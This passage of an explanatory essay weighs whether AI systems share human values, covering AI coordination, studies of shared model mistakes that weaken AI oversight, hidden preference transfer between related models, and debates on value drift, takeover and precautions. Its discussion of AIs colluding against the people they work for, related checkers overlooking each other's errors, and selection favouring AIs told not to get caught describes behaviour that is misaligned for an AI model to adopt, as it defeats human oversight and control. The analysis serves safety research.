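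They would still have to trust each other long enough to build it. The third reason to expect coordination is that AIs might inspect each other, by reading the other AI's code or by running a copy of that AI in various situations to see whether it keeps its promises.

Sceptics reply that humans also have nearly the same genes and the same kind of brain, yet they fight wars. They also doubt that AIs will have explicit utility functions. If an AI's preferences are spread across billions of parameters, there is no formula to combine with another AI's, and two AIs could merge their goals only in the sense that two people could. Without much better methods of interpreting parameters, inspecting them would be like negotiating by looking at each other's brain scans. An AI that runs a copy of another AI to test it has the same problem as people who do so, because the copy may recognise the test.

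The comparison with humans is weaker for copies of one model, which are much more alike than any two people. In one thought experiment, AI consists of billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, working all over the world, who each decide that things would go better if the copies were in charge. One side of the debate expects most of them to stay loyal to the people they work for, because cooperating even with a near-copy of yourself isn't trivial. That seems plausible if von Neumann had ordinary personal loyalties and ambitions, but if he had cared only about some impartial cause, the copies would all share it and have much less reason to divide.

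Those who expect strong coordination also need not assume that AIs have explicit utility functions. Two AIs could negotiate and jointly design a successor whose values were a compromise, even if neither could write down its own values. A self-improving AI might give itself explicit goals to become harder to manipulate.

A more general argument is that coordination is a competitive advantage. Developers competing in a market can try far more kinds of mind than evolution could, so they should eventually find some that coordinate better than humans. But evolution also favoured cheats, because an organism that benefits from cooperation without contributing can do better than one that contributes. The argument therefore works only if the AIs' cooperation excludes cheats, which requires them to tell who is cheating. This makes mutual inspection the most important disputed point, and AIs will find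 it as hard as people do until somebody works out how to read a network's intentions.

Two AIs with identical values may still fail to coordinate, because each would also have to know that their values match and expect the other to act on them. More intelligent AIs will probably see the benefits of coordination more clearly than people do, but this may improve coordination gradually rather than cause a sudden break with human history.

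People could also lose control to AIs that coordinate badly. The Spanish conquistadors fought one another while they were conquering the Americas.

### Cooperation between agents with different values

AIs may also cooperate without wanting the same things. A baker who wants money and a customer who wants bread can trade for decades. Many political scientists blame wars on failed bargaining, not just on differences in values. Optimists about AI argue that a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability would risk being shut down if it stole wire, so if the law let it own property, it would probably get more paperclips by earning money and buying the wire.

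Critics reply that this works only where crime is unprofitable. People rarely plan elaborate frauds, partly because of social instincts that an AI may lack, so an AI might seriously consider a profitable crime that was hard to trace. Optimists answer that nobody is born respecting contracts. Societies adopted contracts because they were useful, and people then came to care about keeping them, so AIs with similar problems might develop similar motives. Even so, a bargain that suits all the AIs may exclude people, who could eventually have little to offer in return.

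On either view, smooth cooperation between two AIs is weak evidence that they share values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems with the same goals would have a 95% chance of working together without trouble for a year. Two systems with different goals would have an 80% chance, because each knows that the ministry will replace it if it causes problems. The evidence multiplies the odds of shared goals by

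$$\frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19,$$

so an official who started at 50% should rise only to about 54%. It would be more informative if one system gave up something valuable to help the other when nobody could reward or punish it. A quarrel isn't strong evidence of different values either, since two copies that both want the budget for themselves will quarrel over it.

### Similar answers

Researchers have found considerable similarity in what different models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. A score near 1 meant that two answers had almost the same meaning. Answers from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average,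 depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some of the overlap was word for word. Two models in the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may be using overlapping data or training on text that other models wrote, but they don't establish the cause.

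A score of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to the same request will resemble each other simply because they are about the same thing. Even when two answers to the same request expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people would have been more original.

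The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 more recent models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Of the answers that contained a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, so two of them picked at random would both use a river about 72% of the time (0.851² ≈ 0.72). However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

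These results suggest that models from different developers have been subject to some of the same influences, which could have affected their values as well as their prose. They are not direct evidence about values, since two people can use the same metaphor and differ in how honest they are.

### Similar mistakes

Two accurate models will agree most of the time just because both are usually right, so it is more informative to ask whether they make the same mistakes. If two models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their mistakes are independent, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong should be

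$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time should match in this way on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, they have covered half the distance from 82% to perfect agreement:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5.$$

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is. They applied it to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers, so that a model wouldn't look typical just because its developer had released several versions of it. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models.

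These are mistakes about facts and reasoning, so they don't show that the models have the same values. They could still cause the ministry's checker to fail. Suppose each system overlooks 10% of forged invoices. Both will overlook only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they overlook the same invoices. The checker would miss these forgeries even if its goal were to catch them.

Goel and colleagues also found that models give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be correct 71% of the time, and those of a larger Llama model 67% of the time, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. The judge could be favoring a related model, but shared mistakes may also explain the result. A judge that holds the same false belief as the model it is judging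 will mark a wrong answer as right, whichever model gave it.

### Preferences that pass between related models

In the same year, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a preference to another through data that seemed unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except properly formatted numbers, then train a "student", which began as the same model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

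If this happened reliably, a developer that trained new models on an older model's output might spread a preference through a family of models, and nobody reading the data would notice. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They could produce it with LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small addition to a model's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. The size of the addition mattered, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They used openly available models because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of the method Cloud and colleagues had used to train its models.

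The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. The researchers then trained it on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. After training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen.

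It would be odd to call this a value, since changing a name in the instructions removed it. The teacher had no lasting preference for wolves to pass on either, because it had only been instructed to prefer them. The experiments don't show whether a goal that a model really pursued could spread in the same way, but they do show that related models can pick up the same quirk in a way that is hard to detect. If two models from one family both vouch for the purchasing system, the officials should give their agreement less weight than two independent opinions.

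### Choices between values

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing values. The researchers used language models to write more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user about to face their company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. A model can follow the instruction or protect the business from a promise that may be false. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and an automated process scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

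At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and the models were widely divided on more than 70,000. Some of the differences were between developers. Anthropic's Claude models tended to emphasise ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's models efficiency. The pattern was more mixed on other values, such as social equity and justice.

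Models from the same developer disagreed too. After the team removed near-duplicates, 26,295 requests sharply divided the five OpenAI models, although OpenAI trains all of them to follow the same published rules. Another 20,790 sharply divided the five Claude models. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version differed by at least three points on 10,160 requests, and Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 9,245.

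The counts don't show how often these models would disagree in ordinary work, because the team wrote the requests to force hard choices and favoured the most divisive ones when removing duplicates. The scores are also only indirect evidence of what the models care about. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that two models share priorities just because they write alike or come from the same company.

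The disagreements don't show that the models' values are far apart, either. Most of the values in the requests were ones a decent person might hold, and two honest officials could easily disagree about whether to write that paragraph for the board.

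## Forecasting preferences over the long run

A ministry that can replace its AI purchasing system in five years only needs to know the system's current preferences and whether they could change before the contract ends. People who wonder whether AIs should one day own property, run companies or govern have to look much further ahead. In a thousand years, AIs may have built many successors, and people will have changed their minds about a lot too. Someone could therefore think that today's AIs have less human-like values than people do, and still doubt that a future shaped by people would be closer to their own ideals than one shaped by AIs.

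### Whether people start out closer to an ideal

In 2024 Barnett compared human and AI futures by the standard of total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever has it. He pointed out that few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, as a total utilitarian might. Most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to help the animals in them. He knew of no country that had tried to raise its birth rate by forcing people to have children. He expected people who became extremely rich to spend most of the money on themselves and their families.

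Barnett expected unaligned AIs to start from many of the same moral concepts as people, but perhaps without some of the intuitions that put people off total utilitarianism. He also thought such AIs might well be conscious and care about conscious experience. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although the last ancestor they share with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may not require anything like a human brain. Barnett concluded that there is no strong reason to expect either kind of future to be better by utilitarian standards, and he used this conclusion to support some controversial claims about the value of alignment research and of delaying AI.

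He used pyramids as an analogy. Humans today aren't very interested in building them, so there is no obvious reason to expect aliens or AIs to be even less interested.

This reasoning depends heavily on the choice of ideal. If hardly anyone pursues an ideal, AIs can't pursue it much less than people do. But millions of people already want an honest civil service, so a large change in values is more likely to reduce support for that ideal than to increase it.

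Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called Barnett's starting point a "weak indifference principle" and thought it mattered little, because people can make much more specific guesses about what AIs will want. He expected current training methods to give AIs messy and very particular values. He also thought AIs would probably want to cause certain outcomes rather than have certain experiences. If so, they might have less reason to care whether anyone is happy.

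Greenblatt also objected to predicting humanity's future from how people behave now. He expected human preferences to change far more in the next ten million years than they have in the last two thousand. This is a good reason not to assume that people will always spend their money on themselves, but on its own it doesn't favour a human future, since preferences can change for the worse. Greenblatt was hopeful because he expected thoughtful people to agree more as they learned more.

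He also thought the average person's selfishness was irrelevant. If humans and AIs are both largely selfish, the comparison depends on the minority on each side who try to do good. He argued that deliberate effort is so effective that most of the good in the future will come from agents who are trying to produce it. Barnett replied that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly. Greenblatt agreed in principle, but expected selfish agents to create far fewer happy beings than agents who wanted there to be many.

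Greenblatt guessed that, by his own standards, the future would be 5 to 20 times less valuable if left to other humans, and 20 to 100 times less valuable if left to unaligned AIs. On those figures, leaving it to humans is only four or five times better than leaving it to unaligned AIs, a smaller gap than the argument suggests.

### A lottery over a million values

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought it "pretty wild" to expect AIs with unknown values to serve utilitarian ideals better than humans, some of whom are known to be utilitarians. He explained why with a toy model.

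Suppose a million possible values are compatible with humanity's broad moral concepts. A value here means a whole outlook, such as utilitarianism. Humans hold a thousand of the million, including yours, and a human future gives each of the thousand equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number *S* of values, picked at random from the same million. The chance that yours is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, its weight is 1/*S*. Its expected weight is therefore

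$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

*S* cancels out, so the result is the same whether the AI has one value or a thousand. In expectation, your value does a thousand times better in the human future.

Shah meant this to show only that, other things being equal, anyone with values should prefer keeping the current set to drawing a new one. The model already allows for Barnett's point about shared concepts, because all million values are compatible with those concepts. An AI does better than a random draw only if it also picks up some of the particular values people hold.

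It might do so. If the AI inherits the whole human set with probability *p* and otherwise draws at random, the expected weight of your value is

$$\frac{p}{1{,}000} + \frac{1-p}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

With *p* = 0.5 this is about 1/1,998, so the human future is only about twice as good for your value. With *p* = 0.1 it is about ten times as good. With *p* = 0.01, a 1% chance that the AI inherits human values, it is about 91 times as good, which is less than a tenth of Shah's factor of a thousand. To get near that factor, one has to be almost certain that the AI won't inherit human values.

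Barnett and Shah disagreed about *p* partly because they had different AIs in mind. Barnett meant whatever companies would build if alignment researchers all quit tomorrow. He assumed that engineers would still train their products to be helpful and agreeable, because nobody would buy them otherwise. He compared such AIs to employees, who don't share all their employer's preferences but are still easy to work with. Shah said that if this was what "unaligned" meant, he might well agree with Barnett, but he would say that alignment had gone fairly well in that case.

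The value of *p* also depends on how AIs come to shape the future. In a related online discussion, one participant pointed out that if AIs have taken control against people's wishes, then people evidently had little control over the AIs' values. AIs willing to lie, steal and kill are also more likely to succeed in a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AIs would inherit human values, and that those AIs would seize power 2% of the time and the others 18% of the time. Among AIs that had seized power, the proportion with human values would be

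$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.18} = 0.1.$$

The human advantage then rises from about two to about ten. The adjustment doesn't apply if AIs gain influence lawfully because people choose to give it to them, which is the kind of future Barnett hopes for.

Drawing values at random is also unrealistic, since some values are probably much more common among intelligent beings than others. Barnett thought utilitarianism might be one of the common ones, because "create lots of good experiences" is a fairly simple idea for any conscious being to reach. If an outlook is so natural that nearly every draw includes it, humans have little advantage in promoting it.

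Shah suggested asking why any humans are utilitarians. He thought simplicity was only part of the explanation, and that people's pleasure, pain and empathy also mattered. AIs may not have these. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain may have evolved to help it learn while it acts. Developers mostly train an AI first and use it afterwards, so it may not need anything like pain. Shah gave about a 20% chance that something along these lines is right, and called the number very made-up.

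Barnett answered that AIs would at least be able to predict what others feel, because this is useful. They might not share those feelings, but he had the impression that utilitarianism was more common among autistic people, who are often described as sharing others' feelings less. Shah didn't think one could extrapolate from this to AIs, because almost all humans share others' feelings to some extent and an AI might not share them at all.

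Shah's rule was that something different from humans will, on average, have fewer human properties. The rule is sensible for a property one knows nothing else about, but developers deliberately train AIs to have some human properties and not others. Barnett thought the pressure was towards AIs that act with inhuman kindness. Shah took the word "inhuman" as an admission that they would be different. Both had a point, since an AI could be kinder than people but for different reasons, and those reasons would affect what it did after centuries of change.

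### Drift between human generations

Barnett asked whether Shah would say the same about children. People don't know what values the next generation will have, except that it will probably share their broad moral concepts, and they could describe unaligned AIs in the same way. Shah might have replied that the next generation will at least be human, but Barnett thought this would imply that moral values are innate rather than cultural. Shah might also have said that human values have historically changed slowly, but utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 or 1,000 years ago, so by Barnett's reasoning it could disappear as easily as it arrived.

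The toy model can include this kind of value drift, meaning change in the values of a population or a line of successors over time. Suppose each human generation keeps the set of a thousand values with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws a new set at random. After *n* generations, your value's expected weight is

$$\frac{0.9^n}{1{,}000} + \frac{1-0.9^n}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

| Generations | Chance that the original set has survived | Human advantage over one random draw |
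|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 35% | 349 times |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6 times |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.03 times |

At 25 years per generation, the advantage almost disappears after 2,500 years, a tiny fraction of the ten million years Greenblatt had in mind. An AI that had an even chance of inheriting today's human values and then never changed them would become the better bet after seven generations. But AIs' values could drift too, perhaps much faster.

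The 0.9 is invented, but any constant chance of losing the set, however small, eventually produces the same result. At 0.99 per generation, the advantage takes about ten times as long to disappear. The drift could also be gradual, with each generation replacing a tenth of its values at random instead of risking the whole set. Your value's expected weight would be practically the same, but about 350 of the original thousand values would remain after ten generations, whereas the first version has a 65% chance of losing the whole set by then. Gradual drift is therefore safer for anyone who cares about many human values rather than one.

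Shah granted that drift could be bad, for example if a future generation found glory only in war and thought it a duty to enslave its enemies. He was less worried about future humans than about AIs because he shares much more background with the humans, so he expects their values to be closer to his. This could be true even if values aren't innate, because the same values might suit many different human cultures but not a culture of AIs.

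In the toy model, this means that humans don't redraw from all million values. If they always draw from the same 10,000, including yours, because human bodies and families make the rest unappealing, your value's expected weight never falls below 1/10,000. That is still 100 times the weight it would get from an AI that draws from the full million. If growing up on human culture restricts AIs to the same 10,000, humans lose this long-run advantage too. Barnett and Shah therefore disagree mostly about whether people keep returning to similar values because of their culture, which AIs partly share, or because of their bodies and brains, which AIs don't share.

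Barnett also asked about other changes, such as genetically engineering people, copying their minds onto computers, or letting a human-level conscious alien species immigrate through a portal. Shah was comfortable with the first two because he expected the resulting values to stay close to his own. He found the aliens more worrying than unaligned AIs of human ability because people would have less control over the aliens. But he found them less worrying than unaligned AI in general, which might become superintelligent.

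Shah's other answer was that drift might stop, because he expected advanced AI to let people set their values and culture much more deliberately. If people in the toy model had stopped the drift after ten generations, the expected advantage would have stayed at 349. But the same tools could also make a generation's mistakes permanent, including those of the generation that loves war.

### Fear of AI and fear of descendants

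The economist Robin Hanson goes further than Barnett and thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future. Carlsmith explains in an essay that Hanson believes human values have changed dramatically, more because of competition, chance, and economic and technological change than because of careful reasoning. Hanson expects this to continue, so even without AI, people ten generations or ten economic doublings from now would have values very different from ours. According to Hanson, anyone who accepts this in descendants but fears it in AIs is treating AIs as an out-group.

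In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson compares this ordinary future with the scenario in which one AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He lists three main differences. First, people would build the AI from metal and mathematics instead of having and raising it as a child, and Hanson asks whether that can matter so much. Second, change would happen much faster, which he finds implausible. Third, a single dominant AI would be less likely than a world of successors to respect the property of obsolete humans.

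The last two differences are larger than his comparison suggests. If values change over 2,500 years, each generation can argue with its children and die of old age among people it mostly understands. The same change over ten years happens to people who are still alive and own things their successors may want, so someone could be calm about the slow change and still have good reasons to fear the fast one.

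Carlsmith doubts that human values have changed as much as Hanson says, if values are judged by what people would think on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have come to agree that it is wrong if someone had explained why, and its abolition would then be a success by his own standards. Carlsmith suspects that once the ancient Greeks understood the modern world, they would be less horrified by it than Hanson expects.

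Even if Hanson is right about the facts, they don't support his relaxed attitude. Suppose future humans' values would drift so far that we would consider their world worthless even after fully understanding it. Carlsmith replies that this would give people who care about the future a reason to do more to steer human values, not a reason to stop worrying about AI.

Hanson might answer that we are glad the Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any being will be glad nobody replaced it with someone else. If we accidentally created a civilisation that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would also be glad we hadn't interfered. He would instead ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they had left our values alone. On his more hopeful account of Aristotle they would be, but Hanson can't give that answer if he thinks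 our values would horrify them even after reflection.

Steering can leave room for progress that we would later endorse, so it doesn't have to mean imposing today's opinions for ever. It also differs from brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has changed Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about choosing who will exist and what they will want. In the next essay in the series, Carlsmith calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but says it points to "a real discomfort".

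### When competition selects the values

In the toy model, values change at random. But if some kinds of agent consistently gain money, influence or copies faster than others, their values will spread regardless of what most agents wanted at first. This has arguably happened to people already. Nobody chose the whole transition to the modern world, and as long as competition is strong, it may be an exaggeration to say that any generation controls the future.

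The biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet all three. Companies use different models for different jobs, developers build new models on old ones or copy their rivals, and the more successful models gain more users. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this process would favour selfish AIs, by which he meant ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

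In one of his examples, some companies tell their AIs not to break the law, and less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. An AI with the second instruction can do everything an AI with the first can do and more, so on average it will make more money. Other companies then have to use the second instruction too or lose business. AIs that design their own successors might go through many generations in minutes, while human generations take decades.

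Even a slight advantage is eventually enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of AIs are ruthless and 99% are careful, and that the ruthless ones spread 10% faster in each generation. The odds of picking a ruthless one after *n* generations are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.1^n.$$

Ruthless AIs are in the majority after 49 generations and make up more than 99% after 100. If only one AI in a million had been ruthless at the start, they would still become the majority, but after 145 generations. When selection is steady, the starting values affect how long the change takes but not the outcome.

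If buyers preferred careful AIs by the same 10%, though, careful AIs would take over the market just as surely. Hendrycks uses the history of web browsers to show that selection works outside biology, and that example is fairly encouraging, since users left Internet Explorer because it was slow, unreliable and insecure. But he also mentions the companies that copied TikTok's short videos, which spread because they were addictive. Selection can also favour an AI simply because it is hard to remove.

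Hanson expects similar pressures to make AIs more like people. He argues that AIs will have to fit into jobs and social roles designed for humans, and that laws will restrain them as they restrain us. He also thinks that owners who test and monitor a profitable AI would probably notice a radical change in its values. Carlsmith objects that an AI can fit into the human economy without having human-like values, and that laws protecting people may stop working once AIs hold most of the military power. The pressure to fit human roles would also weaken as AIs increasingly worked for other AIs.

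Selection also acts on what agents do, so a patient AI that wants a universe full of happy people can survive competition by acquiring resources now and using them to make people happy later. Competition puts more pressure on values that put an agent at a disadvantage every day, such as refusing to lie or sharing profits with people who can't retaliate. The purchasing system's honesty could therefore be more vulnerable than a distant goal that never puts it at a disadvantage.

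Finally, selection needs continuing variety and competition. Computers can copy a program without error, so a dominant group could in principle keep its values unchanged for a very long time and prevent rivals from appearing. Hendrycks expects variety to last because specialised AIs are useful and mixed groups make better decisions, but he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process. Stopping it would protect the starting values from competition, so it would be very important whose values they were.

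### Whether reflection leads to the same place

Competition might make agents' initial values unimportant by changing everyone's values. Reflection might do the same, with a better outcome, if intelligent agents who think long enough tend to reach the same moral conclusions. Petersen argues that AIs would do this even if their makers had set them to work making paperclips.

He starts with a puzzle about how an AI could learn its final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, that reason seems to have been its real goal already, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. He answers that an AI can revise a goal to make its beliefs and desires fit together better. Coherence can guide these revisions but is too formal to be a goal itself. For instance, the AI may find that one part of its goal requires very small paperclips and another rules them out, and it then has to look for a way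 to settle the conflict.

Petersen argues that for an AI that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant, so it will try to pass on its goals to both. It will also see that its human designers tried to pass on their goals to it in the same way. To work out what they meant by "paperclip", it will ask why anyone wanted paperclips, and conclude that paperclips should be useful to somebody. Because its designers got their goals partly from other people, the AI will find no clear place to stop tracing goals back to their sources. It will end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

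The weakest step is the inference that an AI that understands its designers' goals will adopt them. A daughter may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, understand why they wanted this, and still become a dentist. This doesn't make her plans any less coherent. An AI with a vague goal might look to its makers to fill in the details, but it could also use another standard, such as choosing the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy.

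Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and notes that a chain of plausible claims is less plausible than any one of them. For example, six steps that each had an 82% chance of being right, given the ones before, would together have about a 30% chance (0.82⁶). His argument also doesn't cover AIs with goals so simple that they never have to learn them. A factory could perhaps specify one exact paperclip, down to the alloy and dimensions, and he admits that we would then "still be in serious trouble".

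Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, asks a similar question about society as a whole. They believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. They don't conclude that such a future is very unlikely, because people can hit a narrow target by aiming at it, as car makers do.

The essay examines whether there will be widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, defines this as future decision-makers avoiding every major moral mistake, wanting to promote good outcomes, and being able to do so. Knowing the right answer isn't enough, just as it isn't enough for an AI to understand human values.

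They doubt that people's views will converge, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the correct view might be so alien that people who discovered it wouldn't want to act on it. If there aren't, there is no obvious reason for different people to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agree that only pleasant experience matters might disagree about which experiences are best. Convergence could also fail because competition decides the future before people have had time to reflect, a false but catchy idea spreads everywhere, or an early decision binds everyone who comes later.

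Greenblatt is more hopeful about humans. He cares about the values he would hold after reflection, and expects other thoughtful people to reach similar ones, since many of their present disagreements may come from biases. He bases this on broad intuitions and some vague historical evidence, and isn't very confident. Barnett doubts it because there are so many ways to reflect, and he sees no reason why most of them should lead to similar values. He also asked why someone who trusts future humans to do this reflection shouldn't trust AIs to do it.

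Humans may be more likely to agree with each other than with AIs about which arguments are convincing, because they have similar brains and upbringings. But a person alive today shares a human brain with a twelfth-century peasant and a knowledge of twenty-first-century culture with an AI, and it is unclear which matters more for moral reflection. There is some reason to worry about the AI, because developers train it mainly to behave well in short tasks, not to think carefully about its values over many years.

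Convergence has a curious effect on the toy model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that reflection leads every intelligent agent, human or AI, to your values. Otherwise the original weights apply. The expected weights are then

$$0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1{,}000} = 0.1009 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.1000.$$

The chance of universal convergence makes both futures look much better. The human future is now less than 1% better than the AI future, instead of a thousand times better. But the difference between them has only fallen from about 0.0010 to 0.0009, so there is nearly as much reason to prefer the human future as before. If humans converged on your values but AIs did not, the difference would be more than a hundred times its original size. Someone who expects convergence therefore has to say whether it would include AIs.

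Groups with different values may not need to agree if they can trade. Suppose most people care mainly about their own lives, and a small group cares about what happens in distant galaxies. The small group could trade its wealth on Earth for the galaxies, and both sides would get most of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial convergence combined with such trades is a more plausible route to a very good future than full agreement. AIs with unusual values could make these trades too, provided nobody could simply take what they wanted.

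The main danger they see in this route is extortion. A group that doesn't care about suffering could threaten to cause a great deal of it unless others met its demands. Such a threat is most effective against those who care most about preventing suffering, and carrying it out could destroy more value than the trades had created.

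## Deciding under a default, and knowing when to drop it

The ministry will have to accept or reject the purchasing system even if its officials never agree on how likely it is to share their values. Sometimes they don't need to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with dissimilar values would cost the ministry 100 if nobody guarded against it. A full precaution, such as having someone check every order, would prevent the entire loss. If *p* is the probability of dissimilar values and *c* is the cost of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking when

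$$100p > c.$$

Three officials who divide up the possibilities differently might put *p* at 0.33, 0.5 and 0.999. Without a precaution, they would expect to lose 33, 50 and 99.9. All three should accept a precaution that costs 1, so they can order it without agreeing on *p*. If it costs 40, the official who says 0.33 should reject it and the other two should accept.

A cheaper measure may bring them closer together. Suppose the ministry could check only the largest orders, which would cost 10 and prevent half of the loss. The total expected cost of each choice would then be:

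| Probability of dissimilar values | No precaution | Partial precaution | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 33 | 26.5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 60 | 40 |

The officials who put *p* at 0.33 and 0.5 now both prefer the partial check. The full check is best only if *p* is above 0.6, and doing nothing is best only if it is below 0.2. The officials therefore need to agree only on whether *p* is below 0.2, above 0.6 or in between.

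So far the example has assumed that a system with human-like values would do no damage, but people take bribes too. If such a system would cost the ministry 20 on average when nobody checked it, the official who says 0.33 would expect the full precaution to save

$$0.33 \times 100 + 0.67 \times 20 = 46.4,$$

which is more than the 40 it costs. A safeguard that also catches ordinary human dishonesty is easier to justify whatever the default.

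### The same odds under different moral standards

The officials at least agree that losing public money is bad. When the decision is about AIs that might replace humanity, people also disagree about what would count as a loss. Barnett's 2024 essay on unaligned AIs considers three moral perspectives and what each implies about technical alignment work and about delaying advanced AI:

| Moral perspective | Alignment work | Delaying advanced AI |
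|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
| Species-preserving | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
| Concerned with present people | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction or something as bad is below one in three |

Barnett's utilitarian case depends on what would come after humanity. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AIs that killed everyone would probably build their own. Whether replacing humanity in this way would be a great loss by utilitarian standards depends on how human and AI futures compare. In the toy model of a million values, that comparison was very sensitive to what AIs inherit.

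Someone who cares above all about preserving the human species will usually favour delay. In Barnett's example, delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years would cause billions of people to die early but reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. He rejects putting the species first, partly because he thinks it is unfair to other kinds of being.

Most people alive now want to stay alive, so alignment is clearly good for them, but delaying advanced AI might deprive them of medical treatments it would have discovered. Barnett draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones. In this model, if every doubling of a person's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, it can be worth accepting even a one-in-three risk of extinction for the wealth AI might bring. If the benefits of extra income level off, much more caution is justified, unless AI also greatly reduces deaths from other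 causes.

The threshold of one in three does not account for how much of the risk a delay would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people die each year from causes that advanced AI would cure. During a one-year delay, 1% of people would die who could have been saved. Counting only lives, the delay is worth it if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than one percentage point. A delay that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would easily meet that condition, even though 20% is below one in three. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could benefit present people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

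### Keeping the option open

A reader of Barnett's essay objected that even a total utilitarian should generally support alignment work, because it preserves options. If people remain in charge and later decide that AIs with unusual values would make better use of the universe, they can still let those AIs spread.

Barnett replied that this gives human values an arbitrary priority. Either their descendants or AIs will eventually replace the people alive today, so delaying AI favours one kind of successor over another, and people die in the meantime. Another participant added that an option is valuable to you only if you expect the people who hold it to use it sensibly.

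These are good reasons not to treat waiting as harmless. But the objection also relies on the fact that people who keep control can give it up later, while people who lose it to AIs may be unable to get it back, and Barnett's reply doesn't change that. This matters most to someone who is unsure about AI values and expects to learn more. The ministry has the same reason to prefer a one-year contract to a permanent one, even if the permanent one is somewhat cheaper.

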